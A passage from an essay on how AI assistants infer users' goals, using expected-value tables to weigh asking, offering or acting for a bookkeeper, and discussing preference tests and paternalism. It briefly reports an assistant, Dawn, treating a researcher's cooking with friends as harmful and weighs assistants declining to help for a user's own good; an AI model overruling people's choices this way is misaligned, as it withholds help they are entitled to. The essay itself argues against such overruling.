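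When nobody has chosen a mode, the model has to infer the goal, and published tests measure only part of that ability. Bowen Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could track simulated users' changing preferences over up to 60 conversations. The leading models of early 2025 chose the most suitable reply only about half the time. Newer models probably do better, but the test mainly measures whether a model knows what a user prefers, and much less whether it knows why she keeps doing something. The small studies of Tempo and Dawn, which read people's screens, come closer to testing motives. No published test appears to check whether an assistant with access to someone's memory files or screen can tell a routine she likes from one she puts up with.

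### Asking or acting

An assistant that isn't sure can ask, but questions interrupt people. Suppose an assistant could take over a woman's bookkeeping and sees three possible reasons she does it. The values are the same as before, with the freed hour worth zero.

| Why she does the accounts | Probability | What she gains or loses if the assistant takes over |
|---|---|---|
| She puts up with the work | 80% | +2 |
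| She enjoys it | 10% | −2 |
| She is learning the trade | 10% | −3 |

Taking over without asking is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.1 on average, and leaving her alone is worth 0. If she answers a question correctly, the assistant takes over only when that helps her. If the annoyance of being asked lowers the value by 0.2, asking is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4. So asking is best, even though the assistant's first guess would be right four times out of five.

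The assistant should ask whether the user would be just as happy to find the accounts already done. If it instead asks whether she likes bookkeeping, the trainee truthfully says no and loses her practice. The average is then 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, which is no better than not asking.

Asking is worth more when the answer will apply for a long time. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that she dislikes the work, and the only alternative is that she enjoys it. For a single evening, acting is worth 1.96 and asking is worth 1.78, so the assistant should do the receipts without asking. Over 100 evenings, acting is worth 196 and asking once is worth 197.8, so it should ask before taking over the bookkeeping permanently.

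Asking has limits because people can give wrong answers. In the 80% example, asking about a single evening is worse than acting without asking if more than about one in seven answers is wrong. Morewedge and colleagues note that people often know which option they prefer but can't explain why, which is a reason to ask what they prefer rather than why. People can also misjudge how much help will benefit them. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who had worked without AI predicted that it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 3.9. Students who had been allowed to use AI predicted a gain of 3.0 points. Letting people try the help briefly before asking them about it may therefore improve their answers.

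An offer that the bookkeeper can decline has an advantage over a question because her response is a real choice. The assistant could prepare the accounts in a separate file and let her decide whether to open it. A trainee who is tired at ten in the evening might accept an offer that she would have turned down on Sunday while planning her week. Morewedge and colleagues describe a similar pattern among Netflix users, who fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lighter ones. For work that serves a long-term goal, the choice she makes while planning is usually the better guide.

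The assistant doesn't always have to settle on one explanation. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the pantry should allow for several possible motives for the Doritos while continuing to supply the vegetables. Similarly, Gemini could record that a man is often at the golf course and mark the reason as unknown. A reminder about Saturday's junior tournament would be useful whether he loves golf or goes only for his son, so Gemini could send it without knowing which, but it should find out before recommending clubs.

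Google's remedy is for the user to tell Gemini that he doesn't like golf. This works if he notices the mistake. He probably will if he keeps getting advertisements for clubs, but a bookkeeper can't correct an assistant for a shortcut it never mentioned.

Companies can also survey a small group and apply what they learn to similar users. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine finding that 50-year-olds regret eating Doritos while 18-year-old athletes mostly don't. This may be less useful for work, because the workers in Shao and colleagues' survey disagreed so much about the same task.

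Checking later limits the damage from a wrong guess or a wrong answer. Someone who enjoys doing the accounts loses 2 every evening that the assistant does them instead, or 200 over 100 evenings. If the assistant asks again after ten evenings and gives the work back, she loses only 20. The trainee needs a different check, because she may be delighted to have her evenings free even if she is no longer learning. To find out, she would have to do a month's accounts alone, as the students in the trials had to take a test without AI.

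### Whether guessing is paternalistic

Some people will object that an adult who asks for a finished essay has said what she wants, and that an assistant that looks for a deeper goal may be replacing her idea of a good life with its own. Dawn did something like this when it treated a researcher's cooking with friends as harmful to his work. A person's snap choices are also her own, and Agan and colleagues concede that nobody can know her true preferences for certain and that they treat deliberate choices as preferences partly for convenience.

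Recommendation systems and AI assistants can't avoid relying on guesses about what people want. Ranking a feed by predicted clicks depends on the assumption that people want what they click, and writing a student's essay without comment depends on the assumption that the student wants only the finished essay. These assumptions are easy to overlook because they are the default, but they can be just as wrong as a theory about someone's deeper goals.

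That reply justifies guessing, but not overruling people. Liu and colleagues compare assistants unfavorably with a good mentor, who sometimes declines to help because a student needs the practice. But a student usually knows she has a mentor and can find another. The people solving fractions for a few dollars hadn't asked for mentoring. An assistant can use its guess to decide what to ask or offer, and then do what the person chooses.

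The hardest case is a person whose own instructions conflict. Suppose the trainee tells her assistant on Sunday not to do her accounts that week, even if she begs, and on Wednesday night she begs. With her Sunday rule, she binds herself much as the participants at Berkeley did when they chose to commit to their planned work. Whether the assistant refuses or gives in, it is following one of her instructions. One compromise would be to let her cancel the rule at any time, with the change taking effect the next morning.
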